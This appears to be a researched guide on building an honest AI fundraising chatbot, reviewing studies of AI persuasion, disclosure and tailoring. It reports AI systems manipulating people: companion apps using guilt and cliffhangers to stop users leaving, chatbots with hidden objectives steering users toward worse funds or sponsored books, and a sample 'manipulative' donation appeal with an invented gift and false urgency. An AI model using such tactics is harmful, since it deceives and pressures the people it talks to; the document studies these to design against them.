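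Facts about the issue increased signing the least, although they were among the best at changing attitudes. In both studies, groups whose members said they had learned more also changed their attitudes more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but learning had no detectable link with signing. The earlier finding that the number of claims explains persuasion concerned attitudes, so it may not apply to signing. A charity agent that only recites facts about child poverty will probably raise less than one that also explains what a gift does and how to make it. Still, facts about the issue achieved more than two-thirds of the combined strategy's effect, so an operator could allow only those facts and have a working agent.

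Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Both figures are very imprecise because there are so few data points. By a rough calculation, the second could be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong link is still possible. Even so, a builder shouldn't choose strategies for a donation agent by asking people afterwards how they feel about the charity.

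The rise in signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition, while attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't. Many signers may therefore have needed a prompt more than an argument, which is fairly reassuring because they would have been acting on a view they already held. However, the researchers had told the models to hide their persuasive aim, so the results don't show how well any of these strategies works when the agent is open about that aim.

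### A verdict on each strategy

The verdicts below apply to the charity agent. If a verdict has a condition, someone at the operator should check that the condition is met before the agent uses the strategy.

| Strategy | Verdict | It gives a reason when | It becomes a trick or pressure when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Acceptable | The claims are true and the person can follow them | Their number or difficulty does the persuading |
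| Credibility appeal | Acceptable if the rating or report is real and current | It helps the person judge the charity | The authority knows nothing about the charity |
| Selective true evidence | Acceptable if the missing facts wouldn't change the picture | It saves the person's time | It hides the figure a donor would ask for |
| Emotional story | Acceptable if it is real and typical | It shows what a donation does | It is invented, or the one success among many failures |
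| Guilt | Ruled out | The person really did something wrong | It blames them for keeping their own pay |
| Fear | Acceptable if the danger is real and the agent says how large it is | Acting would reduce the danger | The agent exaggerates it or offers no way to reduce it |
| Social norms | Acceptable if the figure is true and describes similar people | Other people's choices are useful information | It threatens disapproval or invents a crowd |
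| Small request, then a larger one | Acceptable if the agent mentions both at the start | The person can choose between them | The first "yes" makes the second request awkward to refuse |
| The agent's own gift or life story | Ruled out | A real donor tells it, or the operator pays | The agent claims it as its own |
| Identity label | Ruled out | The person described themselves that way | Refusing would seem to prove them selfish |
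| Anticipated regret | Acceptable if the agent asks about both choices | It helps the person think ahead | The agent predicts misery after a "no" |
| Planning when and how to act | Acceptable once the person has decided | It removes a practical obstacle | It treats an undecided person as committed |
| Urgency | Acceptable if the deadline exists for some other purpose | Waiting would make the gift less useful | The deadline exists only to hurry people |
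| Asking again after a refusal | Ruled out | The person asked for reminders | The person gives in to end the conversation |

### Facts, stories and feelings

Every message leaves something out, so a builder can't require the agent to tell people everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even influence that only provides information might be manipulative because of which facts the influencer selects. An operator could list the facts that donors most often ask about, such as overheads and whether gifts go into a general fund, and have the agent mention any that bear on its claims. The agent should also answer honestly when someone asks for the best reason not to donate.

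Sometimes the agent unintentionally omits a figure because it has never seen it. A builder should use the objective version of the trickery test, which counts these omissions too, because they mislead the donor as much as deliberate ones and the operator could have supplied the figure.

Emotional stories raise a problem specific to machines. The political theorist Keith Dowding's ideal conditions for persuasion forbid appealing to emotions the persuader doesn't share. If language models have no emotions, this would exclude every moving story an agent could tell. Under most trickery accounts, the only test is whether the feeling suits the facts. This test is more useful because the charity's staff can check the story. They can also make sure the family in it agreed to its use.

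The mood of the whole conversation matters as well as the story. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) had 360 people each talk to one of eight charity chatbots that varied in how optimistic, authoritative and emotional they sounded. People who talked to the pessimistic chatbots felt worse, trusted them less and cared less about the cause, yet tended to donate more. The evidence on donations is weak, because the chatbots' overall personalities had no detectable effect on how much people gave. If the tendency is real, an operator that looked only at donations would pick an agent that made people feel worse and care less about the cause.

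Guilt is the hardest emotion to make a rule about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, making someone feel guilty about preferring a seriously immoral option may not be manipulative, and some people believe it's seriously wrong to keep spare money while children go hungry. If the persuadee raises the subject, the agent can set out that argument, and the person can reply that they give elsewhere or need the money. Asking "Could you live with yourself?" provokes guilt without giving the argument. Banning such appeals would probably lose few donations, since donations were less common in the PersuasionForGood dialogues where persuaders used guilt.

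Fear has little place in a charity appeal because the person being asked to donate isn't in danger. A clinic's agent may need it, since a patient deciding about a vaccine should know what the disease can do. The agent should give the disease's risk as a number, with and without the vaccine, and include the vaccine's own risks. On most accounts of manipulation, some fear is an appropriate response to this information. To exclude fear altogether, a builder would have to keep patients ignorant of the danger.

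### Other people, and the person's idea of themselves

In PersuasionForGood, 54% of the persuadees donated, so "Most people gave something" would have been true but slightly misleading, because many readers would imagine a larger majority. The agent should give the number. An operator could also leave the line out and lose little, because social norms messages did poorly in the trials of health messages. Builders may have to tell a model explicitly not to use social norms messages. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) analysed messages that GPT-4.1 had written to encourage screening. On a scale from 0 to 3, the messages scored 2.06 for social cues, such as responsibility to family, and 1.41 for facts.

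An AI agent can also use another agent to create the appearance of social agreement. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment with 480 people from a Japanese job site that tried to induce conformity by showing them one AI agent being persuaded by another. Even if everyone knows that both agents are machines, the second agent's agreement is no evidence about whether a person should donate, because that agent has no money to give and no stake in the charity. The charity agent therefore shouldn't use a second agent this way.

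Accounts of manipulation differ most on starting with a small request. On the hidden-influence account, it's manipulation if the person can't see the larger request coming. On trickery accounts, it may not be manipulation, because the person need not believe anything false. On a pressure account, it depends on how awkward it is to refuse the second request after agreeing to the first. The builder can satisfy all three by having the agent name the whole range at the start, for example "anything from five cents to the full two dollars". The agent also has to be honest about what the small request would achieve. One persuader in Wang and colleagues' dataset wrote, "Even five cents can help save children's life", which greatly overstates what five cents can do.

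Escalating commitment uses the person's values in the same way. The agent may repeat something the person volunteered, such as having once sponsored a child, but it shouldn't ask whether children deserve help just to quote the answer back. People also don't always act on such commitments. Some persuadees in the 2019 study agreed to donate and then gave nothing.

Identity labels put more pressure on people. An agent that has exchanged a few messages with someone has almost no evidence that they are generous, and once it has called them generous, keeping the money seems to disprove it. Saying "You mentioned that you give blood" is different because it repeats a fact the person chose to share, and they can decide whether it is relevant to this donation.

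An agent can fairly ask people whether they would regret a choice. A patient who skips a vaccine and then falls ill may well regret it, so it is sensible to think about that beforehand. But people can also regret giving away money they needed. An agent that asks about regret over only one option is steering people toward a choice it has already made for them. In the charity case, the sums are so small that strong regret is unlikely either way, so the builder can drop the question.

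The ban on the agent claiming to donate or telling personal stories is the easiest to justify, because a language model has no money or personal history. An operator that wants the benefit of these appeals can fund a real matching donation or have the agent quote a real donor by name, with permission.

### Planning, deadlines and taking no for an answer

Planning did well in the petition experiment and is easy to defend if the person has already decided to act. Someone who wants to donate may only need to know which button to press. But "When would you like to donate?" assumes that an undecided person will donate, so they have to correct the agent to refuse. Planning too early can also drive people away from change, according to clinicians who helped build the stop-smoking chatbot described in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (Ali, Mahmood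 and colleagues, 2025). The team told the chatbot to wait to plan until the smoker was giving fewer reasons to keep smoking.

Lying about a deadline is clearly a trick, but real deadlines are harder to judge. If a fundraiser ends a matching offer at midnight to hurry people, the deadline is real but gives them no independent reason to decide today. This might not count as manipulation under accounts based on trickery, but it might under one based on pressure. The charity agent should mention only deadlines that would exist anyway, such as the day a relief shipment leaves, and should let people come back later when there isn't one.

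Once someone has refused, the agent should stop asking. Philosophers disagree about whether it's manipulative to persist with good arguments, but the agent should stop either way because its approved goal includes accepting the person's decision. Michael Cholbi's work suggests another reason to stop. He argues that people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values, so a "yes" after the fifth request is poor evidence that the person wants to give. If a refusal rests on a factual mistake, such as a belief that the donation would cancel the person's pay, the agent may correct the mistake once. It should then leave the person to reopen the subject.

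### Companion apps and the delayed goodbye

People also refuse by ending the conversation. Companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or partner, often make that harder. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, a model playing the user exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers looked for manipulative replies, including guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and language suggesting that the user couldn't leave.

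In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none, which lowers the overall figure to 31.2% and shows that a companion can let people leave without manipulating them. The audit doesn't show that the companies designed the manipulative replies. On three apps the researchers picked popular characters at random, and one of those apps, Character.ai, advertises millions of user-created characters.

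De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read similar exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
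|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye, including the plea that seemed designed to cause guilt. But guilt didn't explain the extra messages, and neither did enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger helped explain why people replied to all five tactics. In a sample of the conversations that continued, 75% of people said again that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. Guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for months, which a single chat can't test.

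The most effective tactic, the "one more thing" cliffhanger, was also the one people objected to least. They rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it made them no more inclined to quit the app or complain to others. An operator that waited for a backlash would therefore keep this tactic and drop the cruder ones. The charity agent's ban on asking again has to cover cliffhangers too, even when the "one more thing" is a true fact about children.

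### Motivational interviewing as a model

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change, which makes it almost the opposite of a guilt trip. The counsellor mainly asks open questions, reflects back what people say and affirms what they have already achieved. Counsellors call statements in favour of changing "change talk" and statements in favour of carrying on "sustain talk". *New Doc on the Block*, a review of AI systems that use the method, notes that developers want to automate it because clinics often lack the time, training and funding to offer it.

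The method does well on the tests of manipulation, because the reasons are the person's own and the counsellor doesn't need to invent or exaggerate them. But it does steer people, if gently. *MIThinker* (2026) reproduces scales for scoring counsellors, and the top mark for handling sustain talk goes to a clinician who makes a "marked and consistent effort to decrease the depth, strength, or momentum" of the client's arguments for staying the same. Smokers who have asked for help to quit have agreed to this, but the charity's persuadees haven't, and their sustain talk might be "I need this for the bus". The charity agent can borrow the open questions and reflections, but it should take reasons for keeping the money as seriously as reasons for giving it.

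The evidence that chatbots can do this well is promising but thin. Ali and colleagues tested their stop-smoking chatbot, MIBot, on 106 smokers, most of whom had little confidence that they could quit. Their average confidence rose from 2.8 out of 10 before the conversation to 4.5 a week later, but their readiness to quit didn't rise reliably. An automated assessment classed 98% of the chatbot's statements as consistent with the method, compared with 92% in a set of good human demonstrations, though smokers rated its empathy lower than nurses' typical ratings. The study had no control group, and because the researchers selected people for low confidence, some of the rise may be extreme scores drifting back towards the average.

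In a stronger test, Sehgal and colleagues randomly assigned 915 US adults who had never had bowel cancer screening to a motivational interviewing chatbot, a single AI-written message, expert-written material or an unrelated short story. Both AI versions raised people's intention to take a stool test by about 13 points out of 100, compared with 7.5 for the expert material. For colonoscopy, neither did better than the expert material. People spent about three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the single message, but the researchers found no advantage for the chatbot. They also couldn't show that the two were equally effective.

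This trial may be weak evidence about motivational interviewing done properly. The chatbot taught people something in 65% of its turns and invited them to consider another perspective in about 1%, so it mostly gave information, much like the single message. A builder who wants to use this method needs someone to read the conversations and check that the agent is asking about the person's values, because naming the method in the system prompt doesn't guarantee that it will.

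A third study fits the petition results better. In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for people who were undecided about changing their diet. Talking to it strengthened their intention to change soon but didn't increase their knowledge of healthy eating, so, as with the petitions, something other than new information was moving them. It could have been their own reasons, which is how the method is supposed to work. But the researchers had also told the chatbot to encourage people to reflect on the harm their habits might do, so a reviewer would want to check how hard it pressed them.

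Intentions are a weak substitute for action. ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports on 1,297 parents deciding about the HPV vaccine. Ordinary public health materials raised parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a chatbot did, and nothing raised the number who said their child had been vaccinated. *Motivational interviewing chatbot improves lifestyle* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with effects that lasted nine months and lower blood pressure among participants with hypertension, though the blood pressure finding comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis. For now, the case for the method rests more on how it treats people than on how much it changes their behavior.

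### One appeal in three versions

Suppose the agent has already said it's an AI raising money for the charity, and the person has just earned $2. All the figures are invented, and the bold words make the difference.

An acceptable version:

> You can give any part of your $2, **or none of it, and your pay is safe either way**. **Across the whole charity**, 80 cents of every dollar goes to children's programmes, and you can check that in the annual report. The research team will match **whatever you give**. Would you like to donate?

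A borderline version:

> **Most people who chat with me give something.** Across the whole charity, 80 cents of every dollar goes to children's programmes. The research team will match whatever you give **if you decide before midnight**. **You told me children deserve help**, so would you like to donate?

A manipulative version:

> **I've just donated myself**, and **I can tell you're a generous person**. **A child is waiting for your answer right now.** **You'd hate yourself tomorrow** if you kept the whole $2, so **when shall I send it?**

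The acceptable version gives the figure for the whole charity, which is where the money will go. Its donation match, if real, doesn't penalise a small gift.

A reviewer can't judge the borderline version without more facts. "Most people" might mean 54% or 90%, and the agent should say which. The midnight deadline is fair if the team's funding really runs out then. The last bold phrase is a fair reminder only if the person raised the subject unprompted. If the builder can't establish these facts, it's simplest to cut all three phrases, which still leaves a good appeal.

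No change of facts would make the manipulative version acceptable. The agent can't have donated, it has no basis for the compliment, and no child's meal depends on this reply. The line about tomorrow combines guilt with anticipated regret, and the final question assumes a "yes" that the person never gave. A fact-checker would probably flag the donation and the waiting child, but without those claims the message would still rely on flattery and the threat of shame, and it would contain no information about the charity.

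## What the agent must disclose about itself and its aim

The donation appeal is acceptable assuming the agent has already said it's an AI raising money for the charity. An agent can disclose four things about itself, and each helps the person it's trying to persuade in a different way.

| The agent discloses | For example | What the persuadee can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That it is an AI | "I'm an AI, not a person" | Discount any hint of a life story, feelings or money of its own |
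| That it is trying to persuade | "I'm going to ask you for a donation" | Look for what the agent leaves out, or decline the conversation |
| Who set its goal | "The research team running this task set me up" | Allow for that team's interests, and know where to complain |
| Which technique it is using | "I'll explain what donations achieve" | Notice when the agent does something else |

Since August 2026, EU law has required chatbot providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI, but experiments suggest that this disclosure alone does little to reduce an agent's influence.

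### Saying that it is an AI

*Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test of disclosure. The researchers built a chatbot from the PersuasionForGood dialogues and had it ask 790 online workers to give part of their $2 pay to Save the Children. They randomly named it either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)" and showed the name before every message. Overall, 45% of people donated. The label barely affected what people believed: 36.1% of those who saw "Jessie (bot)" thought they had talked to a human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw "Jessie". The messages may have outweighed the label, because the chatbot reused appeals that human persuaders had written, and its script included a promise to donate too.

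People who thought Jessie was human had about 1.6 times the odds of donating. Clumsy replies may explain this, since they both reveal that a chatbot is a bot and make it less persuasive, so the result doesn't prove that honesty reduces donations. Shi and colleagues also found that the bot label reduced donations among people who believed the name they saw. But that comparison leaves out about a third of the "Jessie (bot)" group and two-thirds of the "Jessie" group, so it no longer compares randomly assigned groups.

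Experiments with newer models have found that labeling a message as AI-written makes little difference to how much it persuades. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies. They were told that an AI wrote it, that a human expert wrote it, or nothing about who wrote it. The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed this by about 0.1 points compared with no label and by about 1 point compared with the human label, and both differences could easily be due to chance. Some other studies did find a penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written,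 though people can rate an argument lower and still change their minds as much.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026) tested an AI label in live conversations. Their chatbot tried to persuade 1,500 UK adults to support one of 60 policies, chosen because people had been fairly persuadable on them in an earlier study. Attitudes moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. People seem to have learned nothing new from the label. In every group, at least 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

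People might even resist persuasion less when they know they're talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was human, although a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought that an AI's position was fixed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion, which would leave little point in arguing. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 experiment on conspiracy beliefs by Boissin and colleagues, in which AI was about equally persuasive whether people thought it was an AI or a human. The effect may therefore depend on the topic.

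It is still unacceptable to hide that an agent is an AI. University of Zurich researchers, whose secret accounts on the forum ChangeMyView came to light in 2025, argued that a realistic test required users not to know. The forum's moderators objected that its rules banned undisclosed AI comments and that nobody had agreed to take part in an experiment. That objection holds even if a label would have had little effect on whether people were persuaded, because people are entitled to decide whether to spend their time arguing with a machine. A label would also have exposed the invented identities. Readers might reasonably give extra weight to a trauma counsellor's experience, but not if they know a language model is making it up.

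### When the aim stays hidden

A system can also disclose that it is an AI while hiding its aim. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, people knew they were getting everyday advice from an AI, but not that it might have an incentive to steer them. When the AI had a harmful incentive, such as promoting sponsored products or emotional dependence on itself, it moved beliefs by about 10 points in the intended direction. With no hidden incentive, the average shift was 1.4 points. The study reports an average change of 15.8 points, but that figure counts movement in either direction and includes the control groups, so it doesn't measure manipulation.

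Hidden prosocial incentives produced no detectable shift in the intended direction. This doesn't show that an operator can harmlessly hide a good aim. Shen and colleagues suggest that people may already have agreed with the prosocial positions, leaving little room for change. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, models instructed to hide their aim greatly increased the number of people who signed.

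Hidden aims can also lead people to prefer a worse option. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with one of three AI advisers. One tried to benefit the user, another had a hidden objective, and the third had a hidden objective and a set of psychological tactics. People were more likely to rate the secretly promoted option above the best one with either of the last two advisers than with the first. In financial decisions, the odds were 5.2 times as high with the hidden objective alone and 8.0 times as high with the tactics added. In emotional decisions, they were 5.5 and 5.7 times as high, respectively.

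If 20% of people with the neutral adviser had preferred the worse option, multiplying the odds by 5.2 would raise that to about 57%. That would be a large change, though smaller than "5.2 times the odds" may suggest. The decisions were hypothetical and low-stakes, and the researchers call their findings preliminary. The tactics made no clear difference, so an operator that bans them but keeps a hidden objective may remove very little of the risk.

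In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers make a real choice of book from a large catalogue, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored. People picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with an ordinary search page that ranked those books near the top, and 61.2% of the time with a chatbot that actively promoted them. Only 22.3% of the people who used that chatbot reported noticing any bias, and 14.6% did when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent. People also rated the shopping experience higher with a chatbot than with the search page, even when the chatbot was steering them.

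### Saying what it wants, and for whom

The third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the AI label and a much fuller disclosure. A card said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions, including the order to hide its goal. This cut the shift in attitudes to 6.3 points, about half the shift in the other groups. People in this group argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, though they were hardly any angrier.

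This suggests a remedy for the passivity that Tomaino describes. People who see no point in arguing with an AI may still start looking for flaws once they know its aim is to get something from them. But the card disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The admission that the chatbot was hiding something may have put people off by itself, and an honest charity agent wouldn't need to make that admission.

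Other disclosures have done much less. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked those books "Sponsored". People picked them 55.5% of the time, compared with 61.2% without the warning. That difference could be due to chance, although by a rough calculation the true reduction could be as large as 12 percentage points.

Disclosing a simple nudge afterward also had little effect. In another version, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. Participants in every group could keep their book or take $1 instead, and could change their decision after the researchers revealed the promotion. The share who kept their book fell by 3.2 percentage points in the neutral-description group and by about 5 points in the groups where the chatbot actively persuaded. It fell just as much among people who had seen the warning and labels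 from the start, which suggests that they hadn't fully taken in the earlier disclosure.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested whether knowing who is behind the advice helps. Participants chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was worse in every possible market because of its fees. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of participants who chose that fund by 23.6 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered the same share by 29.3 points. Presenting the chatbot as a service of a bank with a financial interest in the choice made no detectable difference.

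People may need some way to act on a disclosure. Someone who hears an argument about a policy can look for objections, but someone who can't work out which fund is cheaper has little except the advice to rely on. This explanation is untested, and the experiments differ in many other ways. If it's right, the charity agent should link to the charity's accounts when it discloses its aim, because otherwise people can distrust its figures but not check them.

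People also have to notice the disclosure. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes a chatbot that put personalised advertisements into its answers, with a disclosure modelled on Google's sponsored search results. Of 60 people who used it, 29 neither noticed nor clicked on the disclosure. By contrast, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made people stay on the page with the card for at least ten seconds, then kept a banner above and below the chat.

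### Does disclosure turn manipulation into persuasion?

Full disclosure would not end all manipulation, because manipulation is not always hidden. Even if the charity agent first disclosed everything in the table above, it would still be guilt-tripping people by blaming them for keeping their own pay.

Disclosure might make the guilt trip easier to resist, since people may care less about disappointing a machine, but the guilt would still be inappropriate. Announcing an emotional appeal can even add pressure, because a person who stays after the warning may feel they have agreed to sit through it.

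The fund experiment is a different kind of counterexample. The bank's interest was out in the open, yet its chatbot still led people to choose a fund that would leave them with less money whatever the market did. People couldn't tell from the bank's interest which fund was worse. Likewise, knowing that the charity agent is there to raise money doesn't correct a misleading statistic about the charity's spending.

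Disclosure can remove only false beliefs about the speaker or its purpose. It is therefore a full remedy when an agent's only fault is posing as an impartial adviser. For any other fault, the operator has to change the message.

### Does disclosure defeat the purpose?

The evidence doesn't support the worry that nobody will listen to an agent that admits it wants to persuade them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, about half of the persuasive effect remained despite a disclosure far blunter than most operators would write. People who saw the disclosure also kept chatting slightly longer than those who saw none. Participants had to complete two rounds before leaving, though, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would refuse to start.

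Secrecy can also be worse for the operator. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to hide its intent, people picked sponsored books 40.7% of the time, compared with 55.5% when the chatbot came with a warning and labels. An agent that has to avoid looking persuasive can't make its case as strongly as one that is open about its aim.

Disclosure would probably reduce the charity agent's persuasiveness less than a political chatbot's, because asking for a donation reveals the agent's aim anyway. Even if disclosure halved the 21.3 pence that the AI added to the average gift in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, the AI would still add about 10.7 pence, compared with 6.6 for the professional canvassers. Nobody has measured the actual reduction, and a result about attitudes to policies may not carry over to gifts.

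Some of the donations lost this way were surely ones the operator shouldn't have had, if people would have given only because they took the agent for a neutral source. But a warning can also make people distrust true claims, so other lost donations may have been legitimate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how much people argued back, but not whether they got better at telling good arguments from bad ones. An operator could test this by giving people strong and weak arguments for donating, with and without the disclosure, and checking whether the disclosure mainly reduces the effect of the weak ones.

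The damage to the operator's reputation is harder to dismiss. People who saw the full disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A charity that depends on goodwill might test its own wording and decide that a plain donation form is better than a chatbot. Protecting its reputation would be a good reason to drop the agent, but not to hide the agent's purpose.

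### Wording for the charity agent

The agent should disclose its aim before it asks any questions. Otherwise someone might answer "Do you have kids?" as small talk, without knowing that the answer could shape a request for money. A suitable first message would be:

> I'm an AI, not a person. The research team running this task set me up to ask you to give part of your $2 to Save the Children. I'll try to persuade you by explaining what donations achieve, and you can check my figures in the charity's annual report. You can say no or leave at any time without losing any pay. Is it all right if I go on?

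A short banner can stay on the screen for the rest of the conversation:

> AI fundraiser: this chatbot is asking you to donate to Save the Children.

If the person asks for the agent's instructions, the agent should show them or link to where the operator has published them. It should disclose its technique again only when the technique changes, for instance by saying, "I'd like to tell you about one family, because stories often move people more than figures do." Introducing every sentence this way would be tiresome and probably teach people to skip the disclosures. Some tools label tactics for users automatically, which may suit long conversations better.

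Compare a vaguer opening:

> Hi, I'm Jessie, your virtual assistant! I'm here to help you learn about Save the Children.

An operator could defend each part of this as true. But the person being persuaded would expect information and get a request for money, and "virtual assistant" suggests that the agent works for them. The name Jessie isn't necessarily a problem if the agent says clearly that it is a machine.

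The clinic's vaccination agent needs different wording, because the patient came with a question. It should say that the clinic recommends the vaccine to patients the medical guidance covers, and disclose whether the clinic earns anything from each dose. A stop-smoking agent whose users have asked for persuasion can be briefer about its aim, but it should still say who pays for the service, especially if the funder sells nicotine patches.

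All of these statements must match how the agent behaves. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure of purpose depends on what the operator reports, and argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. If the charity agent promises to explain what donations achieve and then flatters people, the disclosure becomes deceptive. The operator should also ask a sample of users afterwards who they were talking to and what its aim was. If a third of them think Jessie was human, as in 2020, the wording has failed, even if the label was prominent.

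## How far the agent may tailor its appeal to the person

Tailoring means changing a message to suit the person reading it, and some kinds are much easier to defend than others. Someone who knows that the agent is soliciting donations may still answer when it asks "Do you have kids?", and the operator then has to decide what the agent may do with the answer.

Tailoring is easiest to defend when it responds to people's questions and stated values. The agent gives the figure for overheads to someone who asks about them, and talks about schools to someone who says they care about schooling. This helps people reason because they get the facts relevant to what they care about. They also remember what they said, so they can see why the agent raised the subject and correct any misunderstanding.

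People disagree about whether an agent may tailor its appeal to traits it has inferred, such as by telling a moving story to someone who seems extroverted. Teachers and doctors also adjust to people, and every fact in a tailored message can be true. But being an extrovert is no reason to give to a charity, and people can't correct a guess they don't know about. Much depends on what the agent changes. An example the person will understand makes the same reasons easier to follow, but an agent that picks whichever emotion works best on their personality type shows the carelessness about reasons that Klenk describes.

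Targeting a weakness such as grief, debt or loneliness is exploitation. Grief can make it harder to think clearly about a charity's appeal or to refuse it, but it doesn't make the charity any better. Such targeting counts as pressure even on Rudinow's narrow account, which requires the persuader to aim at a weakness.

### Does tailoring work?

Tailoring drew wide attention after the 2016 US presidential election, in which the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data on 50 million voters to target political ads. Early experiments suggested that a message is more persuasive when it matches the person's personality. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people rated real Facebook ads, and how well an ad matched a person's openness to experience helped predict how persuasive they found it.

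*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) showed that ChatGPT could write the matched messages itself, such as one iPhone ad for extroverts and another for introverts. In one of the stricter tests, 320 people each saw one phone ad and one political speech. They rated matching messages as more effective, but the researchers detected no increase in what participants would pay for the phone or give to the politician.

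*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested tailoring in live debates. Its 900 participants debated a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of winning greater agreement than a human without it, but that result compares an AI with humans, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was also more persuasive with the information than without it, but the researchers later found a calculation error and fixed it in an *Author Correction* (2026). The corrected estimate is that the information raised GPT-4's odds by 49%, with a plausible range from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

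The largest political experiments found little or no benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages for 8,587 Americans using up to nine facts about each reader. Tailored messages moved opinions by 4.8 points, generic ones by 6.2 and messages tailored to the wrong person by 3.1. The gap between tailored and generic messages could be due to chance, and using more facts didn't detectably help. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested three ways of tailoring conversations in experiments with 76,977 UK adults. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to provide information added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to persuade.

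The evidence on donations is mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested short charity appeals tailored to people's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Participants could donate from a ten-cent bonus. In the first experiment (658 people), tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second (642 people), each tailored appeal received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic one, a gain of about a quarter of a cent. The AI-written appeals were the same in both experiments, so the difference in results came from new human-written appeals, different participants or chance. In the second experiment, people rated the tailored and generic AI appeals as equally persuasive, and appeals tailored to the wrong person as less so.

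### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare. Matz and colleagues mostly compared ads that matched a trait with ads that suited its opposite, so an off-putting mismatch could produce the same gap as a good match. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a similar problem in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues. Tailoring looked like the most effective strategy in three experiments, but when a fourth added a group without tailoring, the difference wasn't significant.

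Researchers also count different things as tailoring. Matz and colleagues used psychological traits, while Salvi and colleagues used demographic facts that may have little to do with a person's views. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what a demographic group believes or reduce it to a stereotype. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they add that their result may be a lower bound on what future models can do.

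Tailoring can also be clumsy. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 407 people discussed a fictional flood barrier with an assistant that argued against expert advice. One version said it would explain things "based on your background" and drew analogies from the person's job or hobby. The version with no tailoring or added warmth was the most persuasive.

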